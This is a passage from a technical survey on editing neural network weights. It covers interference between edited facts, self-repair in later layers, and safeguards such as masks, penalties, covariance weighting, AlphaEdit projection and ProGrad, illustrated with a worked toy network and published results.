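Changing g's own incoming weights cannot affect k, since no path leads from them to k. Changing only the first layer barely affects g on B, but it raises k on A by 1.2, more than it raises the target. Someone who checked only g would miss this and judge the first-layer edit the cleanest of the four. Editing further from the target can therefore reduce side effects on other inputs but increase them on other neurons.

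Neurons that switch on or off make the prediction less accurate. On C, h2 is exactly at zero before the edit, and the gradient is computed as if it were off. The predicted rise in g for the step on all eight weights is therefore 0.92, but g rises by 1.13 because the step creates a small connection from x1 to h2 that switches h2 on. On B, the pre-activation of h1 rises from −1 to −0.82, but h1 stays off, so the change has no effect on either output. A later edit in the same direction could switch h1 on, and the earlier change would then affect the output.

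### Overlap between facts in language models

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived a formula of the same form for ROME and related rank-one methods. They call the activations arriving at the edited layer a fact's key. If an edit changes the layer's output for the edited fact e, it changes the output for another fact j by the same amount multiplied by

p = (kₑᵀ · C⁻¹ · kⱼ) / (kₑᵀ · C⁻¹ · kₑ)

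Here kₑ and kⱼ are the two keys. The matrix C measures how strongly pairs of key entries occur together across many facts, and multiplying by its inverse, C⁻¹, gives less weight to directions that many keys share. Without C⁻¹, the formula is the same as the interference formula above. In the example, the correction makes no difference because A lies midway between B and C.

Hu and colleagues calculated p for pairs of facts in GPT-2, GPT-J and models from the Pythia and Llama families. In every layer, the values peaked sharply near zero and had long tails, so most pairs of facts barely affect each other, while a few overlap strongly. The overlaps were smaller in larger models, which suggests that models with more capacity store facts in directions that are more separate. These overlap terms also add up over many successive edits.

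The near-zero values depend on the correction by C⁻¹. The plain minimum-norm update may cause more interference, because unrelated keys can share a large common part. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) uses a small model of forgetting in which each fact's key is the sum of a vector common to all facts and a random vector of its own. If the common vector has length 0.5 and the random one has length 1, two unrelated keys have a dot product of about 0.25 and squared lengths of about 1.25. A minimum-norm edit to one fact then changes every other fact by about a fifth as much.

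Overlap between two facts' activations predicts how much editing one fact will disturb the other. Before making any edits, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, took the model's activations in a middle layer at the last token of each fact's subject and calculated the cosine between the activations for two facts. They then edited one fact of each pair and measured how far the model's output for the other moved. Across 1,000 pairs, three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between cosine and disturbance was between 0.80 and 0.92 when they measured the shift in all the output scores, and between 0.70 and 0.85 when they measured the change in the probability of the original answer. They had selected the pairs to cover a wide range of disturbances, so correlations among random pairs would probably be lower.

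*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) had proposed GradSim, a measure closer to the formula for several layers. GradSim is the cosine between the gradients of two facts' answer probabilities. In the comparison by Baser and colleagues, its correlations were only 0.31 to 0.69. One likely reason is that GradSim uses the gradient for the whole model, while the editing methods change only a few layers, so most of the gradient is for weights that stay the same. Both measures are cosines, so they also leave out the ratio of lengths that mattered for B and C.

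Overlap can be useful. If an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship, the model's answer about which language he speaks may need to change too. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that closeness between keys helps when a neighbouring fact should change in a compatible way, and causes problems when the two facts need different changes. The formula gives the size of the spread, but a person has to judge whether it is wanted.

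### Polysemantic neurons and shared directions

Unrelated inputs overlap partly because many neurons are polysemantic. If one neuron is active for both French text and computer code, every weight leading out of it carries a signal on both, so an edit computed on French text will also affect code. The target neuron may be polysemantic too. In the example, g responds to B through h2 and to C through h1, although B and C share no active input. Raising g then strengthens its effect on the rest of the network for both B and C.

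*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that the neurons most important for a particular concept often respond to several concepts. Each concept's activations tended to fall within a band of values, so intervening only when the activation was in that band disturbed other concepts less than switching off the whole neuron. A weight edit cannot target a band directly, because its effect on the neuron depends on the inputs to the edited connections, not on the neuron's resulting activation.

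Overlap would remain even if every neuron in a chosen layer had been replaced by a cleaner unit. Researchers call a property that a network represents, such as "French text", a feature, and they usually treat it as a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations. A network can represent more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a mathematical result, the Welch bound, to show how much overlap is unavoidable. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap μ between any two satisfies

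μ² ≥ (d/m − 1) / (d − 1)

Six features in three dimensions must include a pair with an overlap of at least 0.45. With 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, that minimum falls to 0.06, so large networks can keep individual overlaps small. But each feature can have many small overlaps, and a related bound implies that its squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 4,096/256 − 1 = 15 on average.

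An edit's side effects also depend on which features share directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference between features that are active together from interference when only one of them is active. For independent features that each occur with probability p, the chance that both are active is p², while the chance that only one is active grows roughly in proportion to p. In small artificial networks, features that often occur together tended to get separate directions, while features that rarely do were more likely to share one. If large models behave the same way, an edit's side effects will tend to fall on inputs that are quite unlike the edit input and that an editor is unlikely to check.

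Comparing features' directions with their meanings could help find such cases. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) measures the cosine between two features' directions and the similarity of their written descriptions in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. A pair with similar directions but unrelated descriptions is a natural place to look for unexpected effects.

### Interference weights in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the consequences of shared directions in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The model represents each token with 256 numbers but has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, so tokens have to share directions.

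They studied virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one unit on another through those 256 numbers. A virtual weight is a sum of products of real weights, like the path sums from x1, x2 and x3 to g. To avoid polysemantic neurons, they described the MLP block with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the block using 4,096 features. Most of these features are easier to interpret than neurons, though several are still polysemantic. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights.

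They measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions would change without it:

effectiveness = ½ · average of Varₚ(a)

Here a lists the weight's contribution to the score of each possible next token, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability p. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A virtual weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when that weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Interference weights are virtual weights that are ineffective or harmful.

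The study's clearest example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But along the direct path, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from the same token. An edit that weakened those other paths might let connections like this one affect predictions more, although the study didn't test edits.

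Some large virtual weights reflected useful connections and others reflected interference, so size alone did not separate the two. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, large weights favoured the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters and were very helpful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, however, the largest weights favoured Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

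Effectiveness separated helpful weights from harmful ones better, but not completely. Among 1,111 sampled weights, the most effective were all helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed together in the middle of the range. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. In a larger random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. Much of the network's computation is therefore spread over a huge number of small connections, and an edit can disturb many of them without any single large effect.

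Contributions to a feature can also offset each other. In one feature that responds to line breaks in code, the largest positive virtual weights come from the token's position in the text, yet position has little net effect. This is because position also affects the feature through attention, in nearly the opposite way, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. An edit that changed only one of these paths could make the feature depend on position.

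Editing the real weights cannot change one virtual weight alone. For instance, changing one of the 256 numbers that represent "IN" alters its virtual weights to almost all 4,096 output tokens. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of units would give a sparser description of the model, but they have not found such units. Their study shows that interference exists in a trained transformer, but not how much interference an edit to a larger model would add.

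### Later layers that compensate

Side effects also arise after the target neuron, when later parts of the network respond to its new activation in ways that can partly cancel the edit's effect on the output. The evidence comes from experiments that removed components while a language model was running. Researchers first noticed this compensation in GPT-2 Small, among attention heads that supply a person's name. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) later found that removing one attention layer caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have explained the compensation.

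In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with the fall in that score when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair accounts for the other 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it raised the correct token's score above its original value.

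Part of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually makes the model's list of activations smaller overall, and dividing by this smaller size enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could explain about 30% of the repair. They attribute another part to a few neurons that normally counteract the head's output and stop when it is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most self-repair is of this second type and involves no switch to a backup. Suppose the example had another neuron, m = ReLU(g), and a final output of g − 0.4·m. On A the output is 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Removing g removes a direct contribution of 3, but the output falls by only 1.8. The difference of 1.2 looks like repair by m, but it arises because m follows the same rule as before and falls to 0 with g. For the same reason, raising g by 1 raises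 the output by only 0.6.

They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these core neurons' activations in steps, from the normal value to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed at every step. For 68 of them, the contribution closely followed a straight line:

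contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values and −1 when they have the opposite ones, and γ is a fixed number for each unit. A unit with negative γ counteracts the core neurons. Of the 68 units, 52 did this and 16 reinforced the core neurons. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two others well. The size of γ was related to how closely a unit's incoming weights matched the core neuron's outgoing weights, so before changing anything, an editor could look for units likely to counteract the core neurons.

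The results do not cover edits that raise a neuron. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and reversed the core neurons but never strengthened them beyond their normal values, and the linear relationship no longer held once they pushed past full reversal. They also studied only one task. In their experiments, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than in the earlier study. The two studies changed different components in different ways, so both figures may be right.

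Their scale also shows why deleting a neuron does not reliably predict the effect of an edit. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement pushes it past its value for the false one, to λ = −2. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives λ = 2, which strengthens the signal for "false". Choosing a target activation avoids this uncertainty.

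Some components seem to stay inactive until others fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied GPT-2 Small on sentences where it must work out that John gave a drink to Mary. Three attention heads normally supply the name, and the model prefers the right name to the wrong one by a margin of 2.57. Removing all three heads changed the margin by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads took over. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together.

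As with h1 on B, relevance computed on the intact model is a poor way to find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component. They instead measured how much the effect of removing each head grew after the three main heads were removed. This identified the backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method on the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea of dormancy even in this circuit. They found that seven of the ten later heads they could test followed their straight-line rule and were already opposing the main heads before any removal.

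Compensation also occurs in image models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing blocks of an image network with making random changes of the same size. Compensation depended on what the removed block computed, and the size of the disturbance did not explain the effect. This fits the view that particular later units are connected to particular earlier ones.

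Compensation for a neuron edit happens in later layers, so it leaves the target's new activation intact. It can still make the edit look ineffective to an editor who judges by the network's output. Raising the target further to overcome the compensation would increase the interference on every other input in the same proportion.

### Where the change travels in edited models

The self-repair studies changed activations temporarily. Two studies from 2026 instead compare language models before and after someone has edited a fact in their weights.

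Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined GPT2-XL and Llama 2 after edits with ROME, MEMIT (which spreads a similar edit over several layers) and fine-tuning. They also studied a method that leaves the weights alone and puts the new fact in the prompt. For each attention and MLP block, they measured how much adding its output h + c to the list h changed the log probability of an answer y:

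contribution = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

They then subtracted each block's contribution in the original model from its contribution after the edit, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each method.

In GPT2-XL, ROME changes only MLP weights in layer 17, and MEMIT changes only those in layers 13 to 17. But most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and later layers. Attention and MLP blocks together reduced support for the old answer. The MLP blocks gave the new answer almost no direct support in GPT2-XL and a little in Llama 2. The pattern was similar for all four methods, even though they intervene in different places.

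Part of this result follows from where the measurement was taken. Cao and colleagues measured contributions at the last token of the prompt, while ROME's edit acts mainly at the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". Only attention can carry information from one token to another, so a change at the subject has to pass through attention to reach the answer. The finding therefore shows the route a successful edit takes, and does not mean that attention would be a better place to change weights.

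The importance of the subject token also helps explain which other facts an edit damages. Different questions about one subject produce similar keys at that token, so the interference formula predicts that editing the answer to one will strongly affect the others. In GPT2-XL, ROME scored 86% for preserving unrelated facts on one set of questions, but only 27% for preserving other facts about the edited subject on a different set. The gap is only rough evidence because the question sets differ, but it agrees with the losses that Pan and colleagues found when they compared ROME with FiNE.

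Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, followed the change in more detail using attribution graphs, which map the active features and their effects on each other and on the answer. Using a transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with 426,000 features, they drew one graph before a MEMIT edit and one after, then looked for features that had appeared or disappeared.

In the main example, the edit made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. New features appeared at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" in layers 7 to 10, within the range that MEMIT had edited, and in late layers at the end of the prompt. The features that disappeared were mostly in layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, where the model had been preparing the old answer. Besides changing features for the two cities, the edit changed features for topics associated with them, adding ones for Roman mythology and the papacy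 and removing ones for the French Revolution and French ports.

Some of the new features were unrelated to Rome. One with no clear meaning appeared in 12 of 25 edits, at the subject token and in a layer that MEMIT changes. Friedman and Song suggest that it reflects the act of editing rather than any particular fact.

Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the features in the edited prompt's graph after an edit counted as new, and 27.2% of those in the graph before it counted as lost. Most of these changes were small. To filter these out, Friedman and Song measured how much features changed on prompts about other subjects with the same original answer, such as other places in Paris, and kept only features whose change exceeded the 99th percentile of those changes. This left 14.0% of the features on the gained side and 3.2% on the lost side.

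To check whether the selected features mattered, they changed groups of them in the unedited model. They set new features to multiples of their activations and lost features to zero or negative multiples, then reported the result for each group at the strength that worked best. On 24 edits, changing the top 5% of the new features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence on the answer. The two selections worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer.

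These maps are only partly reliable because the transcoder was trained to reproduce the original model's behavior. After the edit, it was much less accurate on the edited prompts, though its accuracy on prompts about other subjects barely changed. The graph therefore misses some of the edit's effects, and features may no longer represent quite what they did before. Neither study targeted a single neuron's activation, so their results show how a change to a layer's output spreads, which is likely to be broader than the spread from one neuron.

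## Ways to limit the side effects

An edit made for one input also changes the neuron's output on a second input when the weight change overlaps with the activations the neuron receives on that second input. Most safeguards reduce this overlap, either by forbidding some weight changes or by keeping the update away from the directions of other inputs' activations.

Editing only g's two incoming weights is enough to compare the safeguards. If these weights change by d1 and d2, g rises by 2·d1 + 2·d2 on A, by 4·d2 on B and by 4·d1 on C. The aim is still to raise g on A by 1. Without any safeguard, the edit changes the weights by (0.25, 0.25).

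### Restricting which weights may change

A mask is a list m with a 1 for every weight that may change and a 0 for every weight that may not. The minimum-norm update becomes

Δw = c · (m ⊙ a) / ‖m ⊙ a‖²

where m ⊙ a is the list of arriving activations with the masked entries set to zero. Freezing the weight from h2 gives (0.5, 0), the relevance-guided edit from earlier, which spares B but doubles the side effect on C.

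A mask fully protects an input only if all its activity arrives through frozen connections. This is possible with ReLU neurons, which often output exactly zero, but rare with the smooth activation functions used in many language models. In those models, a mask usually reduces interference without eliminating it. The benefit can still be large. FiNE preserved about twice as many other facts as ROME even when it edited randomly chosen neurons.

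The choice of optimiser can matter too. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) describes an editor that takes gradient steps until the edit meets its condition. RMSProp and similar optimisers, which rescale each weight's step by the size of its gradients, improved the editor's locality. The smallest weight change is therefore not always the least disruptive, so both plain and rescaled gradient steps are worth trying.

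### Penalising changes on reference inputs

Another safeguard uses a set of reference inputs on which the neuron should stay the same. If rⱼ lists the activations arriving on reference input j, the program minimises

(Δw · a − c)² + μ · Σ (Δw · rⱼ)²

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. RMU's second loss term works in the same way.

With B and C as the reference inputs, the two weights are interchangeable, so both change by the same amount d. For μ = 0.5 the expression is (4d − 1)² + 16d², which is smallest at d = 0.125. The update (0.125, 0.125) raises g by 0.5 on all three inputs, so the penalty halves the side effects by halving the edit. For any μ, g rises by 1/(1 + 2μ) on each input, so a stronger penalty shrinks the edit further without making it more selective.

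If B is the only reference input, however, any positive μ gives (0.5, 0), which reaches the target on A and has no effect on B. A penalty can make an edit more selective only if some weight change affects the edit input and the reference inputs differently.

*Gradient Rewiring for Editable Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) uses a looser condition, that the edit must not raise the average loss on the training data. The program stores the gradient of that loss beforehand and removes the part of the edit that would increase the loss. This single condition restricts the edit much less than a condition for every example would, but the loss can still rise on some examples even if the average doesn't. A stricter version splits the training data into groups, stores a gradient for each group, and applies the condition to each one. Both versions rely on gradients, so they are most reliable for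 small edits.

### Weighting by the inverse covariance

The rank-one edits described earlier take account of ordinary activations through the matrix C = Σ rⱼ·rⱼᵀ, which researchers call a covariance matrix although they do not subtract the averages. For a single neuron the update is

Δw = c · C⁻¹a / (aᵀ · C⁻¹ · a)

This reaches the target exactly. Of all the changes that do so, it has the smallest total squared effect on the reference inputs.

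The weighting makes no difference when B and C are equally common, but it does when there are three inputs like B for every one like C. The matrix then has diagonal entries of 16 for h1 and 48 for h2, and zeros elsewhere. The update becomes (0.375, 0.125), which raises g by 0.5 on B and 1.5 on C, instead of 1 on each. The side effect is now smaller on the common inputs and larger on the rare one, and the total squared effect over the four inputs falls from 4 to 3.

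The penalty gives an update in the same direction as the covariance-weighted one, but multiplied by s/(s + μ), where s = aᵀ·C⁻¹·a. When B and C are equally common, s is 0.5, so setting μ to 0.5 halves the update.

Calculating C requires a pass over many ordinary inputs, but an editor can reuse it for later edits to the same layer. C has an inverse only if the reference activations span every direction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, an earlier version of their work on skin lesions, that a key outside that span can harm existing behaviour. The part of the key outside the span cannot affect the reference inputs, because its dot product with each of their activations is zero, so the risk is to inputs that the reference set does not represent.

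When an edit covers several layers, the curvature of a preservation loss can replace C. This loss measures how far the network's outputs have moved from the original ones. *CurvDelta* (2026) splits the weight change into directions with curvatures λᵢ and calls the distance moved in each direction αᵢ. Keeping the loss below ε then requires

Σ λᵢ · αᵢ² ≤ 2ε

An edit of a given size has the smallest side effects in directions with low curvature, so the method allows changes only in those directions. This is an approximation that holds near the original weights.

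Calculating the exact curvature is impractical for large networks. *CrispEdit* (2026) tests approximations on a small network trained to read handwritten digits and then retrained on pictures of clothing. Several estimates that need less computation balanced keeping the old skill and learning the new one nearly as well as the exact curvature did.

### Projecting the update

A projection removes from the update every direction that the reference inputs use. Let P be the matrix that does this. The smallest update that reaches the target is then

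Δw = c · Pa / ‖Pa‖²

With B protected, Pa is (2, 0) and the update is (0.5, 0), the same as with the mask. Unlike a mask, which can only protect individual connections, a projection can protect any combination of them.

Projecting an already calculated update is not enough, because projection can weaken the edit. Projecting (0.25, 0.25) gives (0.25, 0), which raises g on A by only 0.5. Scaling the projected update up to (0.5, 0) reaches the target but raises g on C by 2, twice as much as the unprotected edit. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes the same weakening in language models, where projection can leave an edit too weak if its key lies largely in directions that existing keys use.

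Protecting both B and C leaves no possible edit. Their activations, (0, 4) and (4, 0), span both dimensions, so P removes any edit completely. The table compares the safeguards.

| Safeguard | Change to g's weights | g on A | g on B | g on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.25, 0.25) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Mask on h2's weight, or projection protecting B | (0.5, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Covariance weighting, B three times as common as C | (0.375, 0.125) | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
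| Penalty of 0.5 on B and C | (0.125, 0.125) | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Projection protecting B and C | (0, 0) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

A neuron with n free incoming weights and r independent protected directions has n − r directions left for editing. An exact edit is possible only if the edit input's activations have a nonzero component in those remaining directions. A reference input adds no restriction if its activations are a linear combination of those of the other reference inputs. If r equals n, the neuron's incoming weights cannot change.

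Freeing more weights can make room. With the first layer free as well, raising the weight from x2 to h1 from −1 to 0 takes g on A to 4 and leaves g unchanged on B and C. It also doubles k on A, from 2 to 4. Changing three weights avoids this too:

- x2 to h1, from −1 to −0.5
- x2 to h2, from 1 to 2.5
- x3 to h2, from 1 to 0.5

On A, h1 is now 2.5 and h2 is 3, so g is 4 and k is still 2. Both outputs keep their old values on B and C. However, the sum of squared changes is 2.75, 22 times the sum for the unprotected edit to g's own weights.

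### AlphaEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) uses projection when editing facts in language models. It changes *W*, the matrix of outgoing weights in an MLP block, to alter the block's output rather than a neuron's activation. The algebra is the same, with a fact's key in place of *a*.

Let K₀ hold the keys of the reference facts, usually 100,000 taken from Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues calculate the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the reference keys use it. They build P from the directions with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 and find the update ΔP that minimises

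‖(W + ΔP)·K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP·Kₚ‖²

Here K₁ and V₁ are the keys and target outputs of the new facts, and Kₚ holds the keys of facts edited earlier. The reference facts no longer appear in the formula because P already protects them, but only a penalty protects the earlier edits.

The middle term limits the size of the update, so an edit can fall slightly short. In the example, with B protected, the update is (0.4, 0), which raises g on A by 0.8. The projection takes little computation because it does not depend on the new facts and needs to be calculated only once.

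Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using the CounterFact questions. They compared AlphaEdit with MEMIT, which penalises changes on the reference facts instead of projecting those changes out. In the table, "nearby facts" are facts of the same kind about related subjects.

| Model | Method | New answer preferred | Nearby facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.85 | 89.48 |
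| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.65 | 51.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.22 | 83.11 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.55 | 63.64 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 75.48 |

AlphaEdit was clearly better than MEMIT, but it still lost about 22 points on nearby facts in Llama 3 and 8 in GPT-J. The proof covers the reference keys, but the key for a test question about another subject can have a large part outside their span.

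On the ZsRE questions, AlphaEdit barely changed GPT-J's score for unrelated questions, which was 27.42 before editing and 28.29 after. AlphaEdit's low score in the earlier comparison with critical paths therefore reflects how few of these questions GPT-J could answer to begin with, and isn't evidence of damage.

Fang and colleagues also tested general language skills. Models edited with AlphaEdit kept these skills after 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with other methods fell towards zero after 2,000. Adding the projection to three of those methods improved the edited models' general skills by 42.65% on average.

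### Criticism of the projection

The proof requires directions that no reference key uses. But each key has far fewer entries than there are reference facts, so the keys for 100,000 facts will normally span every direction, as B and C do in the example. *BetaEdit* (2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has no zero eigenvalues, which leaves no directions to project onto. *EvoEdit* (2025) explains that the cut-off is necessary for this reason and makes the projection approximate.

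Suppose the reference set in the example contains B and an input whose activations at g are (0.05, 0). The second direction has an eigenvalue of 0.05² = 0.0025, below the cut-off, so the method treats it as free. The edit (0.5, 0) then changes g on that input by 0.025. One such change hardly matters, but forty similar edits would change g by 1 in total.

*BetaEdit* measured this leakage in language models. The leakage grew with the number of edits and was often larger than with MEMIT, which has no projection. *FisherEdit* (2026) also raises the possibility that the strength of the size limit and the choice of cut-off, rather than the projection, protect existing knowledge.

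Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the official code, matched the main scores for 2,000 edits, and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer to the old one only 48–49% of the time, about the same as guessing. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered to 97.83% and Llama 3 8B to 69.35%, but the other two had not recovered. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether GPT-J's recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation, so the exact point of failure is uncertain.

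Other skills also declined. In Llama 3 8B, the score on the academic test MMLU fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and the model's ability to refuse unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000. The edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found a bug in the text-generation code, but fixing it did not restore coherence.

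The method worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where edits succeeded 99.80% of the time and preservation of nearby facts fell only from 84.01% to 79.97%. It failed on two other models. Phi-3 preferred the new answer 46.35% of the time before editing and 48.85% afterwards. Gemma 2 preferred the new answer only 45.25% of the time after editing, and its preservation of nearby facts fell from 86.08% to 55.24%.

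Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma 2's normalisation after the MLP block breaks the method's assumptions. This could explain why the edits missed their targets. It explains the lost facts less well, because if the block's output doesn't change, its normalised output doesn't either.

### Inputs unlike the reference set

The activations arriving on any new input have a part inside the span of the reference activations and a part outside it. A projected update has no effect on the part inside. The entire change therefore comes from the part outside:

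change on the new input = Δw · (part of a′ outside the reference span)

An input similar to the reference set lies mostly within the protected directions, so its output changes little. Protection can increase the side effect on an input that relies on other directions, because the projection concentrates the edit in those directions and makes it larger. This is why protecting B raised the side effect on C from 1 to 2.

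The three-weight edit has the same weakness. It keeps both outputs exact on B and C, but it changes g on a new input, (0, 4, 0). Before the edit, h1 is 0, h2 is 4 and g is 2. Afterwards, h2 is 10 and g is 5, a rise three times as large as the intended one on A. None of the inputs used to design the edit relied mainly on x2, so nothing prevented a large increase in the weight from x2 to h2.

*Moir* (2026) shows that penalties, covariance weighting and AlphaEdit all account for ordinary inputs only through the covariance of the chosen reference activations. If the reference set contains only short facts from Wikipedia, directions used mainly in conversation or computer code appear safe to change. This might contribute to the incoherent text that Suresh and Hariharan observed, though they did not test this. A broader reference set would protect more behaviour but leave fewer directions available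 for the edit.

The projection may protect even a reference input only partially. *X-Edit* (2026) applies it to medical image transformers, using a set of anchor images as the reference. It stores only their covariance matrix, so editing doesn't require the hospital's original images. The protected keys come from one summary token per image, but the image-patch tokens pass through the same edited weights, so their outputs can change. Any attention layers after the edited block can carry those changes back to the summary token.

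### ProGrad

Some methods use an optimisation program to guarantee that an edit meets its conditions. Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced ProGrad, which guarantees properties of the gradient of the output with respect to the input. It can therefore force a gradient-based relevance map to take a chosen form. The problem is to find new weights θ̂ that minimise

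‖θ̂ − θ‖ subject to ∂N(x; θ̂)/∂x ∈ Q for every listed input x

Here θ holds the old weights, N is the network's output and Q is a set of linear conditions, such as upper and lower limits on each entry of the gradient.

Solving this exactly is very hard in general because weights in successive layers multiply and ReLU neurons can switch on or off. ProGrad simplifies the problem as follows.

1. The editor chooses the last few layers of the network and freezes everything before them.
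2. Within these layers, only the first weight matrix and the biases can change, so the program never has to multiply two unknown weights.
3. The program requires every ReLU neuron in these layers to stay on or off, as before, on each listed input. This is also a linear condition.
4. The gradient on each listed input is now a linear formula in the unknown weights. A standard solver for linear programs finds the smallest change that meets all the conditions.

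Any solution satisfies the original conditions exactly, apart from rounding. If the program finds no solution, a suitable edit that switches a neuron on or off might still exist.

Suppose we want the gradient of g with respect to x2 to be zero on A, where it is currently −0.5. Raising the weight that connects x2 to h1 from −1 to −0.5 achieves this and keeps every neuron on. The gradient is still 0.5 on B and goes from −1 to −0.5 on C, because the condition applied only to A.

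The edit also raises g on A from 3 to 3.5. ProGrad accepts linear conditions on outputs, so the editor could require g on A to stay at 3. Setting the bias of h1 to −0.5 would satisfy this but lower g on C from 4 to 3.5. The guarantee covers only what the editor has listed, and the only protection for everything else is that the total weight change is small.

Tao and Thakur first tested ProGrad on noisy images from ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs. They chose images that a classifier got wrong although it recognised the clean originals, and required the Grad-CAM map for each image to closely match the map for its original. For language models, they chose film-review sentences that the model misclassified but a larger model classified correctly, and required the integrated-gradients scores for the words to match the larger model's. They changed only the final layer of each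 network. The table shows results, in percent, for the larger of the two sets of inputs for each network.

| Network | Listed inputs | Conditions met before | Best fine-tuning method | ProGrad | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1,000 images | 30.85 | 34.34 | 100 | 78.31 | 77.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 images | 31.21 | 31.67 | 100 | 76.13 | 74.33 |
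| Llama 3.2 1B | 200 sentences | 38.15 | 67.07 | 100 | 60.55 | 59.63 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 200 sentences | 35.73 | 37.75 | 100 | 85.89 | 88.07 |

ProGrad met every condition, while the fine-tuning methods fell far short. It took between 10 minutes and 4 hours for these sets. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1 to 2 points, and accuracy on film reviews fell slightly in Llama and rose in Qwen. Matching a better model's relevance map therefore does not guarantee better answers.

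The guarantee did not extend to similar images. Tao and Thakur tested the edited ResNet-152 on 4,000 images like the listed ones but with different amounts of noise, and allowed twice as much deviation from the wanted maps. Editing raised the share of conditions met from 32.98% to 42.35%, compared with 36.16% for the best fine-tuning method.

In another test, they trained a small network to approximate a mathematical function whose gradient has known limits. The trained network's gradient exceeded these limits at 4.30% of the 2,048 training points. ProGrad removed every violation in 10 seconds and reduced the network's output error more than a hundredfold, partly because they also set the program to minimise that error. The guarantee still applies only at the training points.

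APRNN, an earlier method by Tao, Thakur and others, sets linear conditions on a network's outputs instead of its gradients, and can cover whole regions of inputs as well as single points. An editor could treat a target neuron as the output and guarantee its activation the same way. But each protected input or region would add conditions to the program, and as with B and C, enough conditions could rule out any edit.

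## Testing whether an edit worked and lasted

Even a guarantee like ProGrad's covers only the inputs that the editor listed, so an edited network still needs testing. A full test answers four questions:

- Did the target neuron's activation change on the edit input?
- Did the network's behaviour change?
- Does the change hold on varied inputs, such as a reworded question or another photograph of the same object?
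- Does behaviour on unrelated inputs stay the same?

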